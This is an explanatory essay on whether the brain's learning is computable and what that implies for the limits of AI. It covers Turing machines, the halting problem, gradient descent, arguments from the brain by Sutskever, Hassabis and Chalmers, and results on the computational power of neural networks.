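# Whether the brain's learning is computable, and what that implies for the limits of AI

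## What computable, non-computable and neural network mean

The human brain is a network of nerve cells that lets people learn languages, prove theorems and plan their lives. Artificial neural networks are computer programs loosely modeled on it. Many AI researchers reason that if a brain can have general intelligence, an artificial network can too. This reasoning fails if the brain relies on some process that no computer can carry out. A few philosophers and physicists, most famously Roger Penrose, have argued that it does. Logicians gave the phrase "no computer can carry out" an exact meaning in the 1930s, before electronic computers existed.

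### Turing machines and computable functions

In 1936 a "computer" was a person, a clerk who worked through long calculations by rule. The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to know what such a clerk could calculate in principle. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he compared the clerk to a simple imaginary machine, now known as a Turing machine. It has a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table of rules specifies what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. The machine's only advantage over a real device is that its tape never runs out.

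Turing's first example is a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, using four states. In state 1 it prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it moves right again, leaving a blank square for rough work, and enters state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and enters state 4. In state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1. Turing then showed how to write any such table of rules as a whole number. The number for this machine has 47 digits.

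Because a machine's table can be coded as a number, it can be written on a tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the coded table of any other machine from its own tape and does whatever that machine would have done. Modern computers work on the same principle. In *Will AI Succeed?*, which defends the view that thinking is probably computable, Rapaport (2022) describes laptops and smartphones as physical versions of the universal machine, with apps as the programs on the tape.

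A mathematical function pairs each input with one output. It is computable if some Turing machine, given any of the inputs, stops after a finite number of steps with the right output. Addition is computable, and so is the function that takes a number n and gives the nth digit of π. A function can be non-computable only if it has infinitely many inputs, because some program can store the answers to any finite list of questions, such as an exam, and look them up. That program exists even if nobody knows which one it is.

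### The Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Alan Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can compute whatever can be worked out by an "effective method", the logicians' term for a rule-governed procedure. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines such a method as a finite number of exact instructions that, if carried out without error, give the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry them out with only paper and pencil, and would need no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

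The Church-Turing thesis links an informal idea to a formal one, so it is not an ordinary theorem, and logicians accept it on other grounds. One is that different definitions of computability agree. In 1936 Church gave a definition based on repeated substitution in formulas. It looked nothing like Turing's machine with a tape, but Turing proved that both definitions picked out the same functions. Every later attempt at an exact definition has picked out those functions too. This agreement is impressive but not conclusive, since equivalent definitions could all share the same mistake.

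Turing's more direct argument starts from the limits of the clerk. A person can tell apart only finitely many symbols and can take in only a few at a glance. In Turing's example, nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting the digits. He also assumed that only finitely many of the clerk's states of mind matter to the calculation. A machine can then have one internal state for each of these and copy the clerk's work step by step. Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure but objected to the assumption about states of mind. He argued that a mind keeps developing as a person uses it, so the number of its states might grow without limit.

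The Church–Turing thesis concerns a person who follows instructions, and a working brain is not obviously doing that. The physical Church–Turing thesis is a separate, stronger claim that a computer can simulate every physical process, including those in the brain. Writers often conflate the two. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, for instance, calls the physical claim simply the "Church–Turing thesis". But Church and Turing argued only about calculation by rule, and their arguments don't support the physical claim. Citing the original thesis is therefore not enough to show that the brain is computable.

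### Why no program can decide whether every program halts

There are real numbers (numbers with finite or endless decimal expansions) that no machine can compute. Programs can be put in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can contain all the real numbers, so some have no program that computes them. This argument does not give a natural example of a problem that no program can solve, but the halting problem is one.

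Some programs finish and others run for ever. Take a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that no such number exists, is false. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it may stop the next day or never. The halting problem is to write one program that takes any program and any input and always correctly determines, in finite time, whether that program halts on that input.

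No such program exists. The usual proof, given in Hamkins and Nenu's *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), goes as follows.

1. Suppose that there is such a program, and call it Decider.
2. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so one program can take another program's text as its input. It can even take its own.
3. Use Decider to build a new program, Contrary. Given the text of a program P, Contrary first runs Decider to find out whether P would halt if it had its own text as input. If Decider's answer is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops at once.
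4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Decider's answer is that Contrary halts, Contrary loops for ever. If the answer is that Contrary runs for ever, it halts.
5. Either way Decider has given a wrong answer, although by assumption it never does. So there is no such program as Decider.

The proof does not depend on speed or memory, so a better computer would not help. It rules out only a single checker that is right about all programs. As Rapaport stresses, a programmer can still write a checker that is right about one given program, or about many.

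In 1936, Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. It takes only a small step to get from there to halting. Textbooks usually credit the halting proof to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in his paper. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

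### Non-computable, intractable and unpredictable

People arguing about the brain often confuse non-computability with other kinds of difficulty. The halting problem is non-computable because no procedure can solve it for every input, however much time and memory are available.

An intractable problem does have a procedure for solving it, but the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases are impractical to solve. For example, a clerk can check whether a logical formula is true no matter which of its simple statements are true or false by going through every combination. With 10 simple statements there are 1,024 combinations. With 100 there are about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more statements in the same time.

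Cleverer methods are quick on many formulas, but nobody has found one that is quick on all of them. Most computer scientists believe none exists, though this has not been proved. This kind of hardness usually describes the worst case. In Mole's example, some sequences of blocks in the computer game Tetris are extremely hard to play well, but that reveals little about how hard the random sequences that players actually meet are.

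A process is unpredictable, in the sense used here, when small errors in the starting data grow until they make the forecast useless. Mathematicians call such a process chaotic. A very simple example is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop any whole part, and repeat. Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 again. Suppose someone measures the starting value as 0.200001, an error of one millionth. After ten steps the true value is 0.8 and the forecast is still good, at 0.801. After eighteen steps the true value is again 0.8, but the forecast is 0.062.

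Every step of this process is computable and takes little computation. The forecast fails because the initial measurement is imprecise, so a faster computer would not improve it, though halving the initial error would add one more accurate step. Weather behaves in much the same way. A program can produce realistic storms for years and still fail to predict which day next month will be stormy. The term "complexity theory" adds to the confusion, because some writers use it for the study of the resources that computations need and others use it for the study of chaotic systems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* record. If the brain turned out to be chaotic, it would be hard to forecast what a particular person will say next, but it would not follow that any step in the brain's working is non-computable.

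### Artificial neural networks and how they learn

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, the strength of that connection, and adds the results. It then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, one whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. If a unit receives 2 and 1 over connections with weights 0.5 and −0.3, the sum is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the unit passes on 0.7. If the second weight were −3, the sum would be −2 and the unit would pass on 0.

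Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do nothing that one layer could not, just as tripling a number and then doubling it is the same as multiplying it by six. The nonlinear function lets layers build up complicated relations between input and output, and theorems show that large enough networks of this kind can approximate a very wide range of functions.

Programmers start with random weights and let a training procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, adjust them. The procedure measures the network's error on examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

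One weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let a unit have a single input x = 2, a weight w = 0.5 and a desired output of 3. Its actual output is w × x = 1. (The sum is positive, so the nonlinear function leaves it alone.) Take the error to be the square of the difference between actual and desired output:

error = (w × x − 3)² = (1 − 3)² = 4

The gradient is the rate at which this error changes as w changes. By ordinary calculus it is

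gradient = 2 × x × (w × x − 3) = 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8

The minus sign means that the error falls as w rises. Gradient descent subtracts from the weight a small multiple of the gradient, here one tenth of it:

new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The output is now 2.6 and the error has dropped from 4 to 0.16. A second update takes w to 1.46 and the error to 0.0064, and further updates bring w closer to 1.5, where the error is zero. Too large a step can increase the error. With a multiple of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first update would overshoot to w = 2.9 and the error would rise from 4 to 7.84.

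Training a large network adjusts billions of weights together over a vast number of examples. The backpropagation algorithm makes this practical. It works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, and finds the gradient for every weight in one pass. Gradient descent then uses these gradients to improve the current weights, but in general it is not guaranteed to reach the best possible ones.

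### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

The biological counterpart of a unit is the neuron, or nerve cell. A human brain has roughly 86 billion of them. A neuron receives signals from other neurons, some of which make it more likely to fire and others less likely. When their combined effect passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along its output fibre. The pulse reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses, where it usually releases a chemical that acts on the receiving cell. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. When one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the synapse between them often grows stronger for hours or longer. Neuroscientists call such changes synaptic plasticity and regard them as a main basis of learning and memory. The weights in an artificial network correspond to synaptic strengths, though a unit is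 far simpler than a living cell.

### Why a non-computable process would matter

Every step in the training example above was arithmetic that Turing's clerk could have done with a pencil. Given enough time, the clerk could do the same for a network with billions of weights. An ordinary artificial network runs on a digital computer, which stores each number with a fixed number of digits and changes those numbers only by following a program. Even the "random" starting weights normally come from a program. Rapaport points out that a programmer could in principle write any neural-network or machine-learning algorithm for a Turing machine, though doing so would be impractical. Everything an ordinary artificial network does, during training or afterwards, is therefore computable.

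No equally simple argument applies to the brain, because nobody wrote a program for it and it does not run on a digital computer. If all the processes behind human thought are computable, then some program can reproduce what they achieve. The remaining questions are whether a network could arrive at such a program through training and what resources that would take. If some capacity of the brain amounts to a non-computable function, then every artificial network that runs on a digital computer, regardless of its size or training time, must give a wrong answer or no answer for some inputs to that function.

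## The argument that the brain shows what neural networks can do

In June 2025 the University of Toronto gave an honorary degree to Ilya Sutskever, a former graduate student there. He had since co-founded the organisation that developed ChatGPT (Kalvapalle, 2025). Sutskever told the audience that he expects AI to match every human ability. He argued that the brain is "a biological computer", so a digital computer should be able to do the same things, and an AI could learn anything that he or anyone in the hall could learn. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he relied on intuition rather than technical detail.

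Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a more careful version of the argument in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (*Daedalus*, 2026). He defines artificial general intelligence as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and he uses the mind as the standard because the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. He also describes the brain as "a biological approximation to a Turing machine", which in theory could learn anything computable.

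Comparing the brain to a Turing machine doesn't by itself show that a computer can match a brain. Turing's clerk shows that a person with enough paper can do whatever a Turing machine can. The argument requires the converse, that a Turing machine can do whatever a brain can. Hassabis doesn't claim to have shown this. He treats what a Turing machine can model as an open question, and suggests only that "maybe" ordinary computers could simulate or learn most natural systems.

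### Earlier versions

The idea dates back to at least 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that fires when enough of its inputs are firing and otherwise stays silent. A neuron with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both inputs do, so it performs the logical operation "and". With a threshold of one, it performs "or". McCulloch and Pitts stated that networks of such neurons, if supplied with a tape, could compute everything a Turing machine can and nothing more. This claim covers only the idealised neurons.

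Turing did not think the brain was a digital computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in a passage that Rapaport quotes, he wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", meaning one that moves between separate states in definite jumps. He thought this hardly mattered if the aim was to hold a conversation indistinguishable from a person's. His example was an analogue calculating device that gives slightly different values of π on different occasions. A digital computer can't predict which value will come next, but it can pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would have trouble telling the two machines apart. Turing also suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to program an adult's.

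Five years later, the proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every aspect of learning.

The philosopher David Chalmers made the idea into a formal argument, which he calls the emulation argument, in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average person. Emulating a brain, in his sense, means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour approximately. He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

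Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Such a system may not be computable, because a law of nature might relate quantities in a way that no program could calculate. His case for the second step relies on the further claim that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, which is the physical Church–Turing thesis. Someone who rejects that thesis can therefore agree that the brain is a machine and still reject the argument.

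### The premises

Applied to artificial neural networks, the argument needs four premises.

1. The brain is a physical system, and it produces human cognitive capacities.
2. What the brain does in producing them, including the way it learns, is computable to the accuracy that matters.
3. Artificial neural networks can compute whatever is computable.
4. People can find the right network with attainable amounts of data, time and energy.

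If the first three premises are true, some artificial network could in principle have every human cognitive capacity. The conclusion that anyone could build one also requires premise 4.

Few scientists would dispute that the brain is physical and that it produces thought. According to Chalmers, the main way to deny this is a strong form of dualism, in which the mind is non-physical and acts on the brain, changing what a person does. He has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this stronger form, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. John Searle and Ned Block objected instead that a perfect emulation might behave intelligently and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. The same approach works here, since a cognitive capacity is something a system can do, whatever it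 experiences.

Most of the dispute is over premise 2, that the brain's work is computable. The premise only requires this "to the accuracy that matters", which makes it easier to satisfy than it first looks. Even if chaos made a simulated brain drift away from what the original person says and does, the simulation could still reason and learn as well as that person. Rapaport (2024) similarly argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that human intelligence covers a range, and an artificial system only has to fall somewhere within it. The premise has to include learning because a program that copied an adult's present skills but could never learn new ones would lack one of the most important human capacities.

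An essay in the magazine The New Atlantis argues that nobody can program a whole-brain emulation without first knowing which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation could leave out. This is a serious obstacle to copying a brain, but it matters less for training a network, because training adjusts the weights until the performance is right, whether or not the programmer understands how brains achieve it. Premise 2 requires only that some computable process have the same capacities as the brain.

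Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, argued that human skill depends on a largely unconscious grasp of situations that explicit rules cannot capture. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus still accepted that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units. Dreyfus's criticism therefore applies much more to programs made of hand-written rules than to neural networks. Rapaport thinks trained networks have since gone a long way towards modelling the unspoken know-how that Dreyfus had in mind.

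Premise 3 is a mathematical claim whose truth depends on how much memory and numerical precision a network has. Even when it holds, it guarantees only that suitable weights exist. A network with a billion weights has an enormous number of possible settings, and knowing that one of them works doesn't help anyone find it.

Chalmers offers an evolutionary argument that bears on this search, the subject of premise 4. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. The argument's weak point is that evolution may have succeeded by luck. Any intelligent observers would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet, so its success on Earth is poor evidence that success was likely. Chalmers himself lists enormous luck among the ways to resist the argument, along with a history too complex to duplicate. Hassabis is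 optimistic for a different reason. Natural things such as cells and mountains have stable structures that have survived over time, and he infers that they have patterns a neural network could learn, with most of the computation done in advance during training.

### Is the brain's learning the learning of a neural network?

Premises 1 to 3 could all be true even if the brain worked nothing like an artificial network. A computer might reproduce thought by simulating the chemistry of every cell, though this would take an impractical amount of computation. Many AI researchers believe the stronger claim that the brain itself learns as a neural network does, by adjusting the strengths of its connections in response to experience.

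In the *Ilya Sutskever* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever recalled that a belief of this kind had guided his early work. A person can recognise an object in about 100 milliseconds, and in that time each neuron can fire only about ten times. Recognition therefore takes only about ten sequential steps, roughly as many as a ten-layer network performs. He concluded that a large network of about that depth could also recognise objects, and that training it on enough labelled examples "must succeed".

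This was a good guess. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with eight layers of adjustable weights, which won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. But "must" was too strong. The timing of neurons suggests that a shallow network can recognise objects, but only if an artificial unit can compute roughly as much as a living neuron. Even then, the timing does not show that training will find the right weights, and gradient descent cannot guarantee that it will. The calculation also covers only quick recognition, whereas someone who spends an afternoon on a proof has time for hundreds of thousands of successive firings.

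If the stronger premise is true, it supports premises 2 and 3. The brain's learning would then consist of changes in connection strength that a computer could calculate, and a neural network would be the right sort of system to make them. Premise 4 also becomes more plausible. A child becomes a competent adult in about twenty years, with a brain that uses roughly 20 watts, so some way of adjusting connections must work with modest amounts of experience and energy. This support is limited because a baby's brain starts with wiring that evolution has shaped, whereas an artificial network usually starts with random weights. The brain's method of adjusting its connections may also be very different from gradient descent.

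The shared word "neural" is not evidence that artificial networks can do what brains do. Artificial units are far simpler than living neurons, and whether that difference matters for thought is a question for neuroscience.

### Three conclusions of different strength

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that at least one thing of a certain kind exists, sometimes without showing how to find it. The brain is an existence proof, in this sense, of a physical system with general intelligence. People who appeal to the brain often want to conclude something stronger, either that some computer can have general intelligence or that a neural network trained by present methods can.

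One can consistently accept the weakest conclusion and go no further. A critic writing about one of Chalmers's talks on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) agreed that intelligence comes from the physical brain and rejected dualism. He still found the case for AI unconvincing, because computers had far surpassed people in speed and power without coming close to intelligence. This was a reasonable objection to the view that faster hardware would be enough, but it does not count against the existence of a suitable program, and it described the machines of 2009.

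Concluding that some computer can do what the brain does, and not just that some physical system can, requires the further premise that the brain's work is computable. Chalmers tries to avoid relying on this premise by pointing out that an AI need not be a computational system. Even if Penrose is right that the brain uses quantum processes that no program can reproduce, engineers might build a device that uses them too. Artificial intelligence in a broad sense would then still be possible, but this would not show that neural networks running on ordinary digital computers could do what the brain does.

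The conclusion about present methods goes beyond even premise 4, because a suitable network might be attainable only through a training method that nobody has invented yet. Neither Hassabis nor Sutskever claims that current methods are enough. Hassabis calls it "an open empirical question" whether making today's models larger will produce general intelligence, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that, five months after the Toronto speech, Sutskever predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. He expected 2026 to begin a new "age of research". This is consistent with his speech. If the brain is a computer, a digital machine can in principle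 do what it does, but today's training methods may still be the wrong way to get there.

### No upper limit and no date

The brain shows that at least one level of intelligence is physically possible, but that level need not be the maximum. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, though not when people would build an aeroplane, and aircraft eventually flew faster than any falcon. Chalmers finds it implausible that human beings happen to sit at the limit of possible intelligence, or at a point from which there is no easy path upwards. Evolution had to fit the brain into a skull and run it on slow cells, and neither restriction applies to a computer.

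The brain's existence does not prove that anything more intelligent is possible. Chalmers observes that brain emulation is not an "extendible" method, because beyond a certain point, improving an emulation makes it a more faithful copy without making it more intelligent. Its makers could run it faster or try to modify it, but showing that this would produce greater intelligence requires a separate argument.

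Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. He thought that finding the right algorithms would be a bigger obstacle than building fast enough hardware. He cites earlier dates from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2030. Sutskever spoke in Toronto of three, five or perhaps ten years. The fact that brains are intelligent doesn't imply any of these dates, which rest on estimates of progress in hardware, software or neuroscience.

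### Who has to prove what

Rapaport thinks that the burden of proof lies with people who deny that thought is computable. Computability is a mathematical notion, he argues, so only a mathematical or logical proof, like the one for the halting problem, could show that some part of cognition is not computable. Many people have attempted such a proof, but none has won general acceptance. Meanwhile, programs have taken on many parts of cognition, at least partially. He concludes that there is no known logical reason to think that AI will fail, which is a weaker claim than saying it will succeed. He restates this position in *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026), where he allows that conscious experience may be an exception and warns that "cognition" is a vague term.

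Critics reply that computability is an assumption too. Prinz (2013) observes that Chalmers's case for AI rests on assuming that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whom Rapaport answers in his 2024 article, deny that brains are machines of any kind. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), published on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, holds that human intelligence emerges from non-computational processes, and cites evidence that brains work very differently from digital computers. They do, but this doesn't show that the brain is non-computable, since storms also work very differently from digital computers and computers can simulate them.

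The critics are right that the lack of a disproof does not establish premise 2, since a process can be non-computable without anyone having proved it. Rapaport himself suggests that a proof about cognition may be impossible in either direction, because cognition is an informal idea and proofs need exact definitions. If so, nobody should expect to find a proof that cognition is non-computable even if it is, and the lack of one is weak evidence for premise 2. His demand for a purely mathematical proof also seems too narrow. Mathematics can show that a function is non-computable, but whether humans compute that function is an empirical question. A discovery in physics could also count as a disproof if it revealed a process in neurons that no program could simulate.

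Anyone who claims that computers can acquire every human capacity must therefore support premise 2, and there is considerable evidence for it. Neuroscientists use ordinary equations to simulate how a neuron's electrical pulse arises and how signals pass across a synapse. No brain process they have described in detail has turned out to be non-computable. This does not prove premise 2, since much of the brain remains poorly understood, but it makes computability the better-supported working assumption. To overturn it, a critic would need to name a capacity or physical process and give evidence that no program could reproduce it. Penrose has tried to do this for both mathematical insight and a quantum event inside neurons.

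## What artificial neural networks can compute in principle

The argument from the brain relies on its third premise, that artificial neural networks can compute anything computable. Mathematicians have studied this question since the 1940s. The answer depends on how a network's units connect and how precisely they store numbers.

### The universal approximation theorem

The result that people cite most often is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko published a version of it in 1989 for feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, with a single layer of units in between. Such a network computes

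F(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + c₂σ(a₂·x + b₂) + … + cₖσ(aₖ·x + bₖ)

Here x is a list of d input numbers, k is the number of units and σ is the nonlinear function. For unit 1, a₁·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, b₁ is a constant added to that sum and c₁ is the weight of the unit's output.

The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out Cybenko's theorem. Suppose σ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that it approaches 0 for very negative sums and 1 for very positive ones. Let g be any continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. Then for every margin of error ε > 0, some choice of k and the weights makes |F(x) − g(x)| < ε for all such inputs.

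Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar theorem in the same year by a different method, so the theorem does not depend on Cybenko's proof alone. Wang (2025), in *A note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem*, claims that Cybenko's proof contains a mistake that may be hard to repair. A more general version, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026) state in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, allows any continuous σ that is not a polynomial, including the common function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

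With that function, written r, two units are enough for a rough imitation of squaring:

F(x) = 0.5 × r(x) + r(x − 0.5)

The graph of F has two straight pieces that meet the curve x² at 0, 0.5 and 1. Between those points, they are never more than 0.0625 from it. Ten units give ten pieces and reduce the largest error to 0.0025, and a hundred units reduce it to 0.000025.

The approximation fails outside the interval from 0 to 1. At x = 3, the two-unit network gives 4 and the ten-unit network gives 4.8, but the right answer is 9. The theorem covers only continuous functions on a bounded range of inputs. Yes-or-no decisions are not continuous, because the answer jumps at the boundary between yes and no. Cybenko's result for these decisions is slightly weaker. He proved that a network can get close to the right answer everywhere except in a region of very small volume.

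The theorem also puts no limit on the number of units. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) includes the proviso "provided sufficiently many hidden neurons are used", and that number can be very large. For example, dividing the range of each input into ten parts gives ten pieces for one input but 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred inputs. Many functions have a structure that lets a far smaller network approximate them, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Landgrebe and Smith point out that it also does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

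They add that the theorem applies only to a fixed function from inputs to outputs. This is a fair point about people, whose answers depend on what has happened to them before. One could count a person's whole history as part of the input, but a history can have any length, and the network in the theorem has a fixed number of inputs.

The theorem also fails to establish premise 3 for a more basic reason. A finite table of stored values can describe a continuous function on a bounded range to any fixed accuracy. The theorem even covers continuous functions that no single program can compute to every desired accuracy. Computability concerns procedures that work on inputs of any length, and to carry out such a procedure a network needs some way to keep running for as long as the problem requires.

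### Feedback and finite automata

A recurrent network has feedback, so the outputs of its units at one moment are among their inputs at the next. It can keep computing indefinitely, and its current state can depend on everything that came before.

The oldest recurrent networks consist of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons, which either fire or stay silent. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, credit Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky with proving that these networks are equivalent to finite automata. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of internal states, much like a Turing machine without the tape. Two states are enough to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, because the automaton only has to switch state at each 1.

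No finite automaton can check whether the brackets match in expressions of unlimited length, because it would have to count how many are still open and would eventually run out of states. A finite network of on-off neurons has the same limit. Ten neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible firing patterns, so they cannot keep track of more than 1,023 open brackets. This is why McCulloch and Pitts's networks needed a tape to compute everything a Turing machine can.

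### How a finite network can simulate a Turing machine

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) showed that a recurrent network can do without the tape if its units pass on fractions as well as 0 and 1. The nonlinear function, f, turns sums below 0 into 0 and sums above 1 into 1, and leaves anything in between unchanged. All the weights are rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers).

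Their network stores the tape in two stacks. A stack is a list that allows access only to its top symbol. One stack holds the part of the tape to the left of the scanning head and the other holds the part to the right, so moving the head means taking a symbol off one stack and putting it on the other. A single number between 0 and 1 represents a whole stack. Each place after the point in base 4 holds one symbol, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The stack 1, 0, 1, with the top symbol first, becomes

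q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64

To read the top symbol, a unit computes f(4q − 2). Here 4q − 2 is 23/16, which f cuts off at 1, and the top symbol is indeed 1. To remove ("pop") the top symbol I, the network computes 4q − 2I − 1. In this case that is

4 × 55/64 − 2 − 1 = 7/16 = 1/4 + 3/16

which is the code for 0, 1. Reading the top again gives f(7/4 − 2) = f(−1/4) = 0, as it should. Adding ("pushing") a symbol I means computing q/4 + I/2 + 1/4, so pushing the 1 back on gives 7/64 + 3/4 = 55/64 again.

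Using the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between the codes for stacks with 0 on top, which are all below 1/2, and the codes for stacks with 1 on top, which are all at least 3/4. A simple function like f can therefore distinguish the two. Ordinary binary would not leave such a gap, because the codes for 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1 are only 1/16 apart, and similar pairs of longer stacks are even closer.

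With a few more units to apply a particular Turing machine's rules, the network performs each of the machine's steps in four updates. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine. Their result also means that the halting problem applies to neural networks, since no program can determine, for every network of this kind, whether a given unit will ever output 0. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) implements the construction in code and applies it to the bracket problem, using one stack for the unread input and another for the open brackets.

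Trained networks do not work this way. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that the proof assumes arbitrary precision and unlimited running time, whereas a practical recurrent network usually performs one step per input symbol. Each stack symbol takes two binary digits, and the common 32-bit number format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so one such number can hold a stack of only 12 symbols.

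### Infinitely precise weights

Siegelmann and Sontag chose simple fractions (rational numbers) as the weights in this construction to keep the network computable. If a weight can be any real number, with infinitely many digits, a network can in theory compute functions that no Turing machine can.

The stack code lets a network solve the halting problem if one of its weights encodes the answers. With all programs numbered, the weight's nth digit in base 4 is 3 if the nth program halts and 1 if it runs for ever. This weight is a well-defined number between 1/3 and 1. To determine whether program n halts, the network copies the weight into a stack, pops n − 1 symbols and reads the next one.

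Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, proved that networks with real-valued weights have unlimited computational power if they may take exponential time. Exponential time is necessary because a weight lists an answer for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols, and the network has to go through the list. For 30 symbols, the list has more than a billion entries. In polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, these networks have limits but can still do more than Turing machines. Cabessa and Strozecki describe the networks within this time limit as equivalent to Turing machines with "advice", a string of extra information that the machine is given and that depends only on the input's length. They also show that the gain depends on how hard the digits of the weights are to describe. If some program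 can print the digits, a Turing machine can do everything the network does.

All the extra power therefore comes from information already in the weight. To set the weight in the halting example, someone would have to know infinitely many answers in advance, and no measurement could confirm that the weight was right. Whether nature contains infinitely precise quantities is a question for physics.

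According to Cabessa and Strozecki, a network whose weights change over time can also have this extra power, even if every weight is only ever 0 or 1. The non-computable information is then in the sequence of weight changes instead of in the digits of one number. A training rule such as gradient descent cannot supply that information, because the rule is itself computable. It could only come from the data, and an artificial network could receive the same data.

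### What noise does to stored symbols

Suppose a disturbance changes the code for the stack 1, 0, 1 by 0.01, from 0.859375 to 0.849375, and no other errors occur. Each pop multiplies the stored value by 4, so it also multiplies the error by 4.

| | Correct value | Value with the error | Reading of the top symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.859375 | 0.849375 | 1 (correct) |
| After one pop | 0.4375 | 0.3975 | 0 (correct) |
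| After two pops | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.36 (should be 1) |

The third symbol is already unreadable. The error grows as it does in the chaotic doubling process, but faster. Making the disturbance a million times smaller would make only ten more symbols readable, because 4¹⁰ is about a million. If a weight encoded an infinite list of answers to the halting problem, the network could read only the first few.

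This problem extends beyond one code. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce such systems to the power of finite automata. Their theorem assumes that the system answers correctly with some fixed probability above one half, and that noise spreads each state smoothly over a range of nearby ones. Nearby states then lead to almost the same range of outcomes, and a bounded space has room for only finitely many states that differ enough to matter. In the conference version, they stress that the result holds even with unlimited time and arbitrary real-valued weights. It also covers networks of spiking neurons, which model nerve cells more closely and carry information in the timing of their pulses.

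If the noise never exceeds some small limit, it does little harm to a network that keeps its states far apart. If a unit that holds either 0 or 1 drifts from 1 to 0.99, a threshold restores it to 1. Maass and Orponen show that for every task a finite automaton can perform, some network performs it without error if the noise is small enough. Under such noise, a network can store a long list across many units but not in a single number.

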